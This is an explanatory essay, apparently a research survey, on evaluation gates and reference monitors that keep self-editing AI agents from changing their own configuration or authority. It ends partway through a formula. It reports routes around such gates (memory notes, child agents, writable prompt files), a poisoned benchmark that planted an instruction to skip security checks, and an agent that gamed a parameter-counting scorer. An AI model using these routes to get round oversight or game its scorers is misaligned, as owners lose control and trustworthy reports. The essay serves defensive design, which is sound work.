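# Independent evaluators as gates on AI agents that change their own configurations

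## The parts of the gate: proposer, evaluator, evidence and configuration

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software fetches documents, runs other programs, stores notes and keeps the model working on a task over many steps. Some agents can change parts of this software. After a failed task, such an agent may rewrite its instructions, save a procedure for next time or write a new tool, and the change affects every later task. Researchers call these agents self-evolving or self-improving.

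An evaluation gate controls such changes by allowing the agent only to propose them. A separate party tests each proposal and accepts or rejects it, and a mechanism outside the agent's control then installs the new version or keeps the old one. Software teams have long tested changes before release in much the same way, but here the agent that proposes the change is also the system being changed.

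The proposer is the agent, or the part of it, that suggests a change to the configuration. The evaluator is the program, model or person that judges the change. The configuration now in force is the incumbent, and the proposed one is the candidate. Evidence is the test results, execution traces (step-by-step logs of what the agent did) and other records that the evaluator uses to decide. The gate consists of a decision rule and the mechanism that enforces the decision, and either can fail while the other works.

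### What a configuration contains

The harness is the software around the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that gives a model tools, memory, sandboxes (closed-off places to run code), permission boundaries, an execution loop and feedback channels. A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls, so much of what makes an agent behave consistently from day to day is in the harness. The agent's configuration is everything someone could edit that shapes its behaviour. In some systems that includes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

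In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to 50 dollars. Staff approve larger refunds.

| Part of the configuration | What it holds in the support agent | A change the agent might propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions on tone, refunds and when to call staff | A clearer rule on damaged goods |
| Memory | Notes on earlier tickets | A new way of choosing which notes to bring up |
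| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment | A script that compares delivery dates |
| Workflow | The order of steps in a ticket | Checking the courier's record before asking for a photo |
| Permissions | The refund limit, access to customer data | A higher refund limit |
| Model weights | The language model itself | Further training on past tickets |

Published definitions divide the configuration differently. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists six parts: the model, the prompt and policy settings, persistent memory, tools, the logic that orders the agent's steps, and governance constraints such as tool permissions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts, and the working system *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has eight. Permissions need different treatment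 from the other parts on Lonkar's list, but the other two lists don't separate them.

Memory is the hardest part to classify. Zhang and colleagues count a new method of retrieving notes as a change to the agent, but treat writing a single note as ordinary work. Chen and colleagues use a wider definition, which counts any stored item that can affect a later decision, including a single memory entry. The wider definition is safer for a gate. A note in the support agent's memory that a certain customer always gets a refund works just like an instruction, and a gate that covered only prompts and code would not check it. But an agent may write hundreds of notes a day, and few evaluators could test each one.

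### How an agent comes to edit itself

Many edits start from a failure. *SkillForge* (2026) describes an agent for cloud technical support whose "skills" are packages of instructions, tools and knowledge. One component analyses failed cases from deployment, another traces them to a flaw in a particular skill, and a third rewrites that skill. Edits can also start from people's corrections. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of high-performance computers, domain experts correct the route the agent took and write down their reasons. These become proposed changes to diagnostic rules, to the instructions of the model that judges answers, and to the knowledge base. Other systems search by generating many variants of a prompt or program, scoring them and building further variants from the best.

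The product may be text or code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a skill, which describes a procedure, from a tool, which is an implementation that the agent can call. Text carries the added risk that the model may not consult the new instruction, or may consult it and not follow it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agents can write useful changes and still gain little from them for either reason.

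*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for editing the harness instead of the model: harness edits need no retraining, they work on commercial models whose weights users cannot change, and people can read and compare them. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, changes to the harness and skills raised the score of GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, from 29.89% to 77.58% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, while its weights stayed fixed. The larger GPT-5.5 scored 37.37% before any such changes. The comparison did not match the costs of the different methods.

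Research on these agents is now extensive. By October 2026 Chen and colleagues had collected 683 papers, though that count includes related work on agent memory and security and so overstates the number of self-editing systems. Few deployed agents appear to use automatic optimisation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agents and found that 34% used prompts that people had written and fixed by hand, 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a model's help, and only 9% used prompts from an automatic optimiser. One of the 20 teams it interviewed had explored automated optimisation. These figures date from late 2025 and cover only prompts, so they may understate current practice.

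The systems closest to real use tend to keep a person involved in deciding which changes to deploy. MOSS rewrites the source code of agents built on OpenClaw, which *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes as a production-grade framework. MOSS requires the user's approval before deploying a new version and can return to the old one if the new one fails its health checks. Reviewers of *AskALCF* likewise keep authority over every change that reaches production. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) would not count such systems as self-evolving, because it reserves the term for agents that decide when and what to modify without human approval at each step. The definition used by Wei and colleagues allows human approval and is more useful for studying gates.

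### The loop from proposal to record

Pu and colleagues divide the cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and follow a coding agent through it. The agent keeps submitting untested patches and identifies this habit as the fault. It proposes adding a line to its prompt that requires a test run before each submission. The candidate prompt is then evaluated on coding tasks that the agent did not use to write it, under external acceptance criteria. If it passes, it becomes part of the agent and affects all later work. A reminder that the agent wrote for a single submission would not count as such a change, because it would not persist.

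Lonkar states explicitly that the system freezes the candidate before the test begins. If the agent could keep adjusting the candidate during the test, the version that went into force might not be the version that passed. In Lonkar's design, the candidate also stays frozen during the canary deployment, a trial release to a small share of real traffic that follows the offline tests.

In the notation of Cai and colleagues, the current agent is *A*ₖ and the proposed modification is *c*. If *c* passes and the system selects it, the next agent is *A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ ⊕ *c*, the current agent with the modification applied. Otherwise the current agent stays, so *A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ. Lonkar distinguishes two outcomes that keep the current agent. Rejection means that the modification broke a fixed requirement or that the evidence shows it falls short, while an inconclusive result means that the data do not settle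 the matter. The record should distinguish them because the proposer needs a different idea after a rejection but may only need a larger test after an inconclusive result.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a working example of such a gate for agents that operate a computer through text commands. The system builds each candidate, checks that it runs and leaves traces, and sends any faults back for a limited number of repairs. It screens candidates on tasks related to the proposal, then puts the selected one through a full set of repeated runs. It adopts the candidate only if the records are valid, the set of runs is complete and the total pass rate is above the declared baseline. The system saves the source code and settings with each version.

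Most earlier systems also decide by a score of this kind. According to *PACE* (2026), several well-known systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent that rewrites its own code), keep changes based on benchmark results, and none treats acceptance as a statistical decision. *AskALCF* has a stricter rule that requires the target cases to improve and a set of control cases to stay stable.

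### Performance and authority

Suppose the shop's support agent makes two proposals after a month of work. Proposal A rewrites its instruction on refunds. The old text gave customers 14 days from purchase to report damage, and the agent had refused refunds to people whose parcels arrived late. The new text counts the 14 days from delivery. Proposal B raises the agent's refund limit from 50 to 200 dollars. The agent's reason is that most slow tickets were waiting for staff to approve a larger payment.

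The shop can test Proposal A's performance by running both versions on the same tickets and counting how many each handles correctly under its refund policy. Proposal B is a decision for whoever owns the money, because it changes how much the agent may pay out with nobody checking. A mistaken refund now costs at most 50 dollars. Under B it could cost 200, and restoring the old limit afterwards would not bring the money back. B might also raise a score because tickets would close faster, but that is no evidence that the larger risk is acceptable.

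Several papers make this separation independently. Under Lonkar's rule, a candidate must pass every mandatory check, such as those on tool permissions and data access, and a high task score cannot offset a failure. Chen and colleagues argue that an update's local success shows that it is useful but does not establish permission for wider use. Wei and colleagues write that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026) is an unreviewed draft and a weak source, but it offers a useful scale with four levels: temporary changes; lasting changes to prompts, memory, tools or workflow; changes to decision rules or weights; and changes of authority. On this view, an agent may propose a wider permission but should not grant it to itself.

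These are design principles, and none of the four works tests them on a deployed agent. In practice, the label on a change may also not match its effect. An instruction that allowed several separate refunds on one order would raise what the agent can pay out even though the figure of 50 stayed in place. Lonkar proposes that the organisation sort changes into risk tiers before any test, with rewording at the low end and permissions for outside actions at the high end. The organisation has to base that sorting on what a change does as well as which file it edits.

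### Why the proposer should not decide

An agent that has just diagnosed a failure can usually propose a sensible-sounding repair. Lonkar lists what can still go wrong: the repair may fit only the recent cases that prompted it, damage tasks that used to go well, slow the agent down or break an operating rule. Suppose the support agent mishandles 10% of tickets and a candidate repair fixes half of them, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the same candidate spoils 6% of the tickets that used to go well, the loss is 5.4 points, and the shop is worse off. Cai and colleagues base their theory on this comparison between gains on failed tasks and losses on earlier successes. The losses are easy to underestimate because a proposer that works from failures mostly sees failed tasks.

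A change can also alter the mechanism that later produces evidence about it. Lonkar mentions prompts, rules for choosing tools and the format in which results reach the evaluator. In the shop, a new instruction might be to close any ticket if the customer has not replied within an hour. If the evaluator counts closed tickets as resolved, the score rises even though the service gets worse. Pu and colleagues report a similar experimental result from a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse.

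Wei and colleagues therefore put the final assessment outside the part of the system the agent can edit. A candidate may revise the agent's internal critics and provisional checks, but it cannot change the final scoring, outcome verification or the records that determine the result. They add that an agent can still exploit existing flaws in the scoring.

In *AgentEvolver*, by contrast, the acting agent both proposes a revision and judges it, and the results are mixed. The framework checks that each reported test refers to a call that took place, that the tested version is the active one and that every case passed, but not whether the tests were good. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent solved 600 of 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, with self-revision switched on and 578 with it off. They did not have the raw records for that comparison. A grader outside the agent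 produced both totals, so they are not evidence that the agent judged its own revisions well. In one of their case studies, the agent produced 40 versions of an investment strategy, and the one it selected failed to show the required advantage. Self-judgment may be good enough for building things, but Zhang and colleagues want independent acceptance tests before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

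### Evidence that develops a change and evidence that confirms it

The support agent wrote proposal A after studying, say, 40 refund tickets that went wrong. Rerunning those tickets would show whether the new text works as the agent intended, but it would show little about how the text handles new tickets, because the agent wrote it to fit those 40. The 40 tickets are development evidence, which is any evidence the proposer could use in making the change. Confirming evidence has to come from cases that played no part in the change.

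Lonkar divides the data into three portions. The proposer uses the development portion freely. The validation portion is for choosing among competing drafts, and repeated use for that purpose makes it unsuitable as final proof. The audit portion stays closed until the candidate, the version it will be compared with, the measures and the pass marks are all fixed. A log records which candidates were tested on which cases and whether any result went back to the proposer.

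That last entry matters because audit evidence can become development evidence. If the evaluator reports that proposal A failed on gift cards and the agent adds a sentence about gift cards, the audit tickets have become development evidence for the revised text, which needs new audit tickets. Zhang and colleagues state the same rule for their own system. Wei and colleagues argue that keeping the test cases secret does not avoid the problem, since the results alone carry information into the next proposal. They point to two published systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, that reuse the same tasks for screening or regression checks during the search.

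New runs are also different from new tasks. The loop for terminal agents repeats runs on its development set and uses the traces for the next round of proposals. Repetition reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but it does not show how the candidate would do on tasks the proposer has never seen. New tasks are scarce, however. A shop may get only a few hundred refund disputes in a month, and under a strict rule every revised proposal uses some of them up.

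### Three grounds for doubting an accepted change

Suppose proposal A has taken effect and the shop's manager wonders whether to trust it. One reason for doubt is that the change may never have gone through the gate. If the agent can write to the file that holds its live instructions, it can bypass the evaluator, however careful the test. Enforcing the gate addresses this doubt, for example with a reference monitor, a small protected component that checks every access.

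The manager may also doubt the decision itself. The test may have been too small or left out the tickets that the old version handled well, or the agent may have tried thirty wordings until one passed by luck. Enforcement doesn't fix any of these problems. Lonkar also points out that, conversely, a statistical bound cannot replace a permission boundary, and a trial release cannot repair an invalid comparison.

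Even with an enforced gate and correct statistics, someone outside the system or the agent itself can shape the evidence. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a poisoned benchmark's tasks led an agent to adopt a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The shop's agent writes the ticket summaries the evaluator works from and chooses which customers to pass on to staff. The tickets that reach the test may then be the ones on which proposal A looks best, whether or not anything in the agent aimed at that result.

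## Making every change pass through the gate

An agent that can write to its own live instructions may bypass the evaluator without intending to evade it. If the shop's support agent has a command line and is asked to fix its refund instruction, it may save the new text over the old. A line in the prompt telling it to submit changes for testing offers little protection, because the agent can edit the prompt too. Software that the agent cannot alter has to enforce the rule.

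### The reference monitor

Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's advice on how to make that safe. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer, but the panel worried that a legitimate user could write programs to alter the operating system that enforced the rules. A self-editing agent is in much the same position, since its ordinary work requires it to write files and run programs.

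The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and allows only the uses on an authorised list. Anderson gives three requirements for the checking mechanism, and each implies a rule about an agent's configuration files.

The mechanism must be tamperproof, because a check can't restrain a program that can change it. The support agent therefore has no write access to the gate's code, the test tickets, the pass marks or the file permissions that protect them. Some of these look like ordinary settings. A pass mark may be one number in a text file, but an agent that could lower it could get its changes approved without improving anything.

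The mechanism must also run on every access. Anderson argues that if a system suspends the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. For an agent, only one small program, the installer, should be able to write to the live configuration. The shop might also have a nightly script that tidies the configuration folder. If the agent can edit that script or choose what it copies, it can bypass the installer, so the shop must protect the script as carefully as the installer or remove the script's write access.

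People must also be able to verify the mechanism, so it has to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. An evaluator can hardly be that small, since it may include a language model, thousands of test tickets and a sandbox to run them in. The installer can be, because it only has to compare a few strings and copy some files. Keeping the installer separate lets the shop verify that the evaluator's decisions are enforced, even though it cannot fully verify that those decisions are right.

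Anderson applies the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory. When the program needed input or output, the operating system handled it, and the register's check did not apply to most of that work. The whole operating system could be treated as the monitor instead, but it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it. Agents can have the same weakness. An agent that cannot write to its own prompt file may still be able to ask a deployment tool with wider rights to do it.

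### Separation of duties

In a 1987 paper on security in commercial computing, David Clark and David Wilson drew on an older accounting rule that nobody should control every step of a transaction. If one clerk prepares a voucher and another issues the cheque, a fraudulent payment needs the help or carelessness of a second person. The same clerk may do both jobs, provided that he never issues a cheque for his own voucher. Clark and Wilson extended the rule to software, so in their model the person who certifies a program may not also run it.

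*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name, developed at Amazon for running agents. Its design rule is that no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. The paper compares this rule to an operating system protection that stops a program from writing to a piece of memory and then executing what it wrote there.

Anderson draws access rights as a matrix, with those who act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. For the shop it might look like this:

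| | Drafts | Frozen candidates | Live configuration | Tests and pass marks | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Read, write | Read | Read | None | Read |
| Evaluator | None | Read | Read | Read | Write |
| Installer | Read | Write | Write | None | Read |
| Shop's owner | Read | Read | Read | Read, write | Read |

The agent can draft changes but cannot approve them, and the evaluator can approve candidates but not alter them. The installer has the most dangerous permission, so it makes no decisions of its own and has to be small. Proposal B, the higher refund limit, would also need the owner's decision, and an organisation may decide that no approval can grant certain powers. A company with several agents could let them test one another's proposals, but it would have to apply the rule to each proposal separately, as with the clerks, and two copies of the same model might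 miss the same problems.

### Proposal A from draft to installation

Proposal A starts the 14-day period for reporting damage at delivery instead of at purchase. With these rights in place, the proposal would take effect in five steps.

1. The agent writes the new instruction in a staging area, a folder that it can edit but that the running agent never loads.
2. When the agent submits the draft, the installer copies it, with the rest of the configuration it would run with, to a store the agent cannot write to. It then computes a hash of the whole set of files.
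3. The evaluator tests the frozen copy against the incumbent. If the candidate passes, the evaluator writes an approval that contains the candidate's hash and the incumbent's.
4. The installer computes both hashes again from the files themselves. If they match the approval, it makes the frozen copy the live configuration.
5. The agent restarts and loads the new instruction. The old configuration stays in the store in case the shop needs to go back to it.

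A cryptographic hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file's bytes. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, applying the modification *c* to the agent in force, *A*ₖ, gives the candidate *A*ₖ ⊕ *c*. The approval contains *H*(*A*ₖ ⊕ *c*) and *H*(*A*ₖ), where *H* is the hash function. The installer activates a set of files *X* only if *H*(*X*) = *H*(*A*ₖ ⊕ *c*) and the live configuration still has the hash *H*(*A*ₖ).

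Suppose someone changes "14 days from delivery" to "40 days from delivery" after the test. The new text has a different hash, so the approval does not cover it, and the installer rejects it even if nobody has noticed the edit. An approval of "the refund prompt, version 7" would not give this protection, because it would cover whatever text had that name at installation.

L3M uses the same method, with a person as the evaluator. Its agents may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the bytes the human read, stored where no agent session can write. The system runs the Makefile only if those bytes are unchanged, so any edit requires a new approval. The hash covers the Makefile, the files it literally includes and the scripts its commands call.

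The hash needs that wider coverage. If the new refund instruction told the agent to follow a separate list of exceptions, and the hash covered only the prompt, a later change to the list would change the policy without invalidating the approval. Some dependencies can't be covered. A configuration can name a commercial model hosted by its developer, but it cannot fix the model's weights, which the developer may update under the same name.

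The approval includes the incumbent's hash because changes interact. The agent might also have proposed checking the courier's record before asking for a photo, and the evaluator might have approved both changes separately against the same incumbent. Installing both would then create a combination that nobody had tested. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found such an effect in an automatically edited coding agent. On the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work done through text commands, the complete set of edits scored 53.3%, slightly below the 56.7% scored by Codex, a harness designed by people. Adding only the edited long-term memory to the original harness produced a better score than Codex's. With both hashes in the approval, installing the first change voids the approval of the second, which then needs a new test. This takes longer, so an agent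 that proposes many small changes may have to queue them or submit several as one candidate.

### When the evaluator gives no verdict

An evaluation may end without a verdict because a test server crashes, a language model returns a reply that no program can parse, or time or money runs out. The installer needs a rule for these cases, and the safe one is to keep the incumbent configuration, which engineers call failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommended the same principle for access control in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where a system refuses access unless permission is explicit.

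The installer should require a valid acceptance before it installs a candidate, rather than treat the absence of a rejection as approval. If it installed any candidate that the evaluator had not rejected within an hour, an overloaded server would let everything through. The rule would also favour bad candidates, because a candidate's own faults can keep the test from finishing. For example, a new workflow that made the agent so slow that its test tickets ran past the hour would be installed without a verdict.

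In a related case, L3M reviews single actions that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. A second model reads the proposed action and returns a verdict of "safe" or "wild". The system treats the action as wild if the reply has no verdict line or if it cannot reach the reviewer. The acting agent may then withdraw the action, find another way or defend it. If the two still disagree after the defence, the case goes to a human. If no human is present, the system rejects the action by default. The person who starts the session can instead choose to approve these cases in advance, so the design fails closed only under the default setting.

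Failing closed can also leave a dangerous configuration in place. For example, the shop may discover that the current instruction lets the agent reveal customers' addresses, and a broken evaluator should not keep that instruction in force. The owner therefore needs a separate way to stop the agent or restore an earlier approved configuration, and the agent must not be able to use it. The record should also show when a test never finished. If it shows only "no change", the owner can't tell whether the evaluator has been broken for weeks or the agent has proposed no worthwhile changes.

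### What existing systems protect

L3M mainly protects authority, while Agentic Harness Engineering protects the measurements that guide an automatic search for better coding agents. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to the gate in the shop example. It describes a research agent that can propose changes to itself.

| | L3M | Infinity Machine | Agentic Harness Engineering |
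|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may edit or propose to edit | Its own copy of its role instructions, its rules for reacting to events, new tools | Prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of advice, the procedure for proposing changes | Prompt, tools, middleware, skills, subagent settings, long-term memory |
| The agent cannot edit | Its powers, its log, the shared role instructions | Scorers, hidden tests, the gate, the budget, the version archive | Run records, the tracer that writes them, the verifier, the model settings |
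| Check before a change takes effect | Whether a new tool stays within existing powers | File policy, then performance and cost | No performance test; results of the next round decide whether the edit stays |

In L3M each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, stored where the agent cannot write. A human issues the first grant. An agent can pass on some of its powers to agents it starts, but it cannot issue a grant to itself. When a session starts, the system turns the grant into capability tokens, and every operation on files, networks or other programs needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use something. On such a system, the support agent could write "you may refund up to 200 dollars" into its own prompt, and the model might then attempt larger refunds, but the payment tool would still refuse them.

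The same system leaves the quality of changes largely to the agent. An agent may freely edit its own copy of its prompt instructions. It can also write a new tool, which the system accepts at the next start if the tool needs no powers the agent lacks. No evaluator checks whether the new text or tool makes the agent better. Only a human can publish an agent's instructions to the shared version that other agents copy. In the shop example, L3M would stop Proposal B and let the agent adopt Proposal A on its own.

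Ganesan divides the Infinity Machine into a kernel, which the agent cannot write to, and a "genome", which it can propose to change. Anything that would let the agent alter its own grade belongs in the kernel. A proposed change fails before any grading if it alters even one byte of a kernel file, changes anything else outside the genome or touches more than 12 files. These checks come first because a score would be meaningless if the change had altered the scorer. Rejecting such changes early also saves money and time, since the one full evaluation that Ganesan describes cost $8.22 and took 57 minutes.

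Candidates that pass this check run on two groups of tasks. Neither group's score may fall by more than 0.03, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times the incumbent's. If a candidate gains more than 0.3, the system holds it for a person to examine. Such a jump is more likely to come from a fault in the test or a leaked answer than from a better prompt. This rule can miss cheating when the incumbent already scores high. Scores normally run from 0 to 1, and in the evaluation Ganesan describes, the incumbent already had 0.927 on one group of tasks and 1.000 on the other. A candidate that cheated its way to a perfect score would have gained at most 0.073, too little to trigger a review.

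That was also the only time the gate evaluated a change that the system had derived itself. The change added four pieces of advice to the playbook. It raised the first score to 0.944, left the second at 1.000 and cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected it. The rejection shows that the cost rule works, but it did not test the kernel's protection, because the change did not touch the kernel. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape the sandbox or read the hidden tests, though he did not search the agents' traces systematically. Even a systematic search would prove little by the standard of Anderson, who held that a system's security remains unknown after a team of skilled attackers fails to break into it.

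Lin and colleagues make the run records, the tracer, the verifier and the model settings read-only for the agent that edits the harness. The model settings are included because switching to a stronger model, or letting the model reason for longer, would raise the score without improving the harness. With these restrictions, ten rounds of edits raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks solved from 69.7% to 77.0%. The agent made its edits using results from the same 89 tasks, so the gain doesn't show whether the edited harness would do better on other tasks.

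Their system adopts edits before it judges them. In each round it runs the current harness, compares the results with the predictions that the agent attached to its last edits, reverts the edits that failed and then makes new ones. On a benchmark a bad edit wastes some computing, but in the shop customers would be subject to the untested refund rule until the next round. The published pseudocode can also attach a score to the wrong version. It takes the pass rate from runs of the harness before the round's new edits, but saves the harness after those edits as the best so far. This may be only a notation error. Storing each score with the hash of the version tested would make the mismatch obvious.

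Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its permission rules in settings files, often on the same machine where it edits code. According to Anthropic's documentation from the first half of 2026, Claude Code's own edits to the folder that holds those settings are not approved automatically, even in the mode that automatically approves ordinary file edits. Organisations can also install managed settings that override user and project settings. When Eisenach and colleagues compared Claude Code with L3M, they ran Claude Code in a mode that skips the permission checks.

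The L3M paper's comparison on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each, gives a rough idea of how much strict enforcement lowers performance. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks in at least one attempt when its agents had a shell (a general command line) and no review. It solved 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the system could undo or had confined in advance. A shell can do almost anything, which makes it useful but hard to police. For example, a rule in the agent's file-editing tool doesn't stop a shell command from writing to the same file. Claude Code, with its checks off, solved 59.5%. The gap between Claude Code and L3M is larger, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of enforcement because L3M had not been tuned for performance. Each task accounts for 2.7 percentage points, so all of these differences are uncertain.

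L3M also has the strongest claim to verification among these systems. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. Its developers proved properties of many individual checks, including the rule that no agent issues a grant to itself. They argue that the checks work together as intended, but have not proved it. The proofs also depend on software that the developers trust without proof, including the Lean compiler and the Linux kernel. Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of code, so L3M as a whole is far from Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to test completely.

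### Routes around the gate

A gate on configuration files controls only changes to those files, and an agent can carry a change from one day to the next in other ways. The most obvious is memory, since a saved note can work like an instruction. The support agent could save Proposal A as a note and follow it without submitting it to the gate. L3M permits something close to this, because the files an agent may edit in its own copy include one for lasting memories, and its text enters the agent's prompt at the next start.

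Ordinary working files can have the same effect. The shop's agent might keep a guide to difficult refunds in a shared folder and consult it every morning. The guide shapes the agent's behaviour as much as the prompt does, though nobody would call it configuration. Someone else could also plant instructions in it. Eisenach and colleagues treat all text a model reads as untrusted, including the instruction files that programmers leave for coding agents. They protect against planted instructions by letting such text change what the model tries to do but not which powers it has.

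An agent that can start other agents has another way around the gate, because it writes their instructions. The support agent could leave its own prompt unchanged and hand every refund ticket to a child agent whose prompt contains Proposal A. L3M checks a child's grant against its parent's when the child starts, and refuses a request for wider powers instead of trimming it. The parent also lends the child part of its allowance of model calls. These rules stop a child from gaining powers that its parent lacks, but they do not test the child's instructions.

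The shop could close these routes by clearing the agent's memory and working files after each session and by giving child agents only approved configurations. But it would lose the useful notes along with the harmful ones. It could instead let the agent save facts about particular tickets without review, but require any note that states a general rule to pass through the gate. Someone or something would then have to sort the notes, and some fit both categories, such as a note that a certain customer always gets a refund.

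People can also bypass the gate, for example when an employee pastes the agent's suggested wording straight into the live prompt. Eisenach and colleagues list human copying among the channels that their tokens do not control. In the Infinity Machine, changes made by people had more effect than the gate, which accepted no changes. Between sessions, the operator added a table of what the agents had already measured to their notes, which Ganesan calls the main way lessons carried over from one session to the next. The operator also rewrote the search strategies by hand. Ganesan classes this as a change to the kernel, and some of the system's best results followed it.

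### Correct enforcement of a wrong decision

A gate that checks every change can still approve bad ones. The Infinity Machine gives examples from its search for solutions to research problems, which uses scorers that the agents cannot write to. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. After a run had reached five parameters, an agent reported a network with only one. It had moved the other four into the program as fixed constants, which the scorer did not count. The scorer was intact and ran every time, but its counting rule was too lenient. The agent's final message mentioned the constants as a risk, so a person reading it could have caught the problem before looking at the score.

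In another run, an agent had to write the scoring task itself, for networks that sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The kernel checked the scorer on eight cases with known answers, and a second agent wrote 23 invalid solutions, all of which the scorer rejected. But the scorer wrongly gave more credit to networks with more comparisons. The checks tested whether it could tell valid solutions from invalid ones, but not whether it gave better solutions higher scores. The run found no improvement on the known record, so the error did no visible harm.

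If the agent cannot change a faulty scorer, the fault remains until a person repairs it. Letting the agent repair it would be worse, and using proofs does not avoid the problem. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M will not compile if a change breaks a proved property, but it will compile if the change weakens the statement of that property. They therefore want someone other than the optimising agent to control both the specification and the evaluation criteria.

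Human approval has a similar limit. A hash can show exactly what the file contained when the owner approved Proposal A, but not whether she read it or noticed that the new text doesn't mention parcels that never arrive.

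## Limits on authority that no test result can raise

Proposal B, the increase in the refund limit from 50 to 200 dollars, needs a decision about authority as well as a test. Suppose the agent has paid 300 refunds within the 50-dollar limit, and staff checked them all and found no mistakes. On one view, a record like this should be enough to raise the limit. On the other, only someone outside the system should be able to raise it, however good the record.

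### Earned autonomy and fixed ceilings

The *Agentic Trust Framework* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets agents earn autonomy over time by passing through promotion gates from "Intern" to "Principal". *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, the highest of which lets an agent merge and deploy code within a set policy. An agent reaches a level for one class of tasks when its test results meet that level's requirements, and the system demotes it automatically if later results worsen.

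The main argument for earned autonomy is that a limit set before anyone has seen the agent work is a guess. If the limit is too low, staff spend their time approving routine refunds and may stop reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes five experiments in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort. A low limit may therefore provide less supervision than it seems to. A record of 300 refunds is better information than a guess, and automatic demotion can reverse a promotion.

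Even a record of 300 small refunds without a mistake is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. It is weaker evidence about large refunds, which may attract people looking for an agent that pays 200 dollars without asking. Jarmak argues that hundreds of clean restarts of a service are no evidence that the same system can safely replace its passwords and keys. She adds that a record describes the model, prompt and harness that produced it. An agent that edits itself may no longer use the configuration that produced its record.

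Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue for a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. They point out that competence is different from resistance to manipulation. An agent that serves honest customers well may still obey an instruction hidden in a message. The agent also helps produce its own record through the tickets it closes and the tests it runs. It gains authority if that record looks good, and demoting it helps only after something has gone wrong.

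Neither side has much evidence from practice. Jarmak traces one suggested threshold for promotion, about 95% of proposals approved without changes, to an article that gave no measurements to support it. According to *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), none of the earlier work it reviews had examined how a policy behaves when it moves a running agent between levels of authority.

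Many designs combine the two positions. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation to move up a level. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets trust separately for each skill and keeps refunds above a threshold under human control, however well the agent does elsewhere. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions based on a reputation score, but only for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible results.

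*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that reduces and restores an agent's authority as the evidence changes, but never above a ceiling set by the person who delegates that authority. In one example, a trading agent has an approved order waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The approval carries the version number of the old limit, so the system rejects the order.

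### A ceiling that evidence cannot move

Zhang and Zhang describe authority as a set of effects. An effect is a type of action on a particular resource, such as a 40-dollar refund on a certain order. When the owner authorises the agent, her grant fixes three things:

- the ceiling *M*, which contains every effect the agent could ever have under this grant
- the starting authority *P*₀, which is the part of the ceiling that is active at first
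- the transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive

Suppose the owner sets the ceiling at refunds of 100 dollars and the starting authority at 50. The software may lower the active limit at any time. It may raise the limit only when the evidence meets a condition in the grant, and it then cuts off anything above the ceiling:

*P*ₜ = *P*′ₜ ∩ *M*

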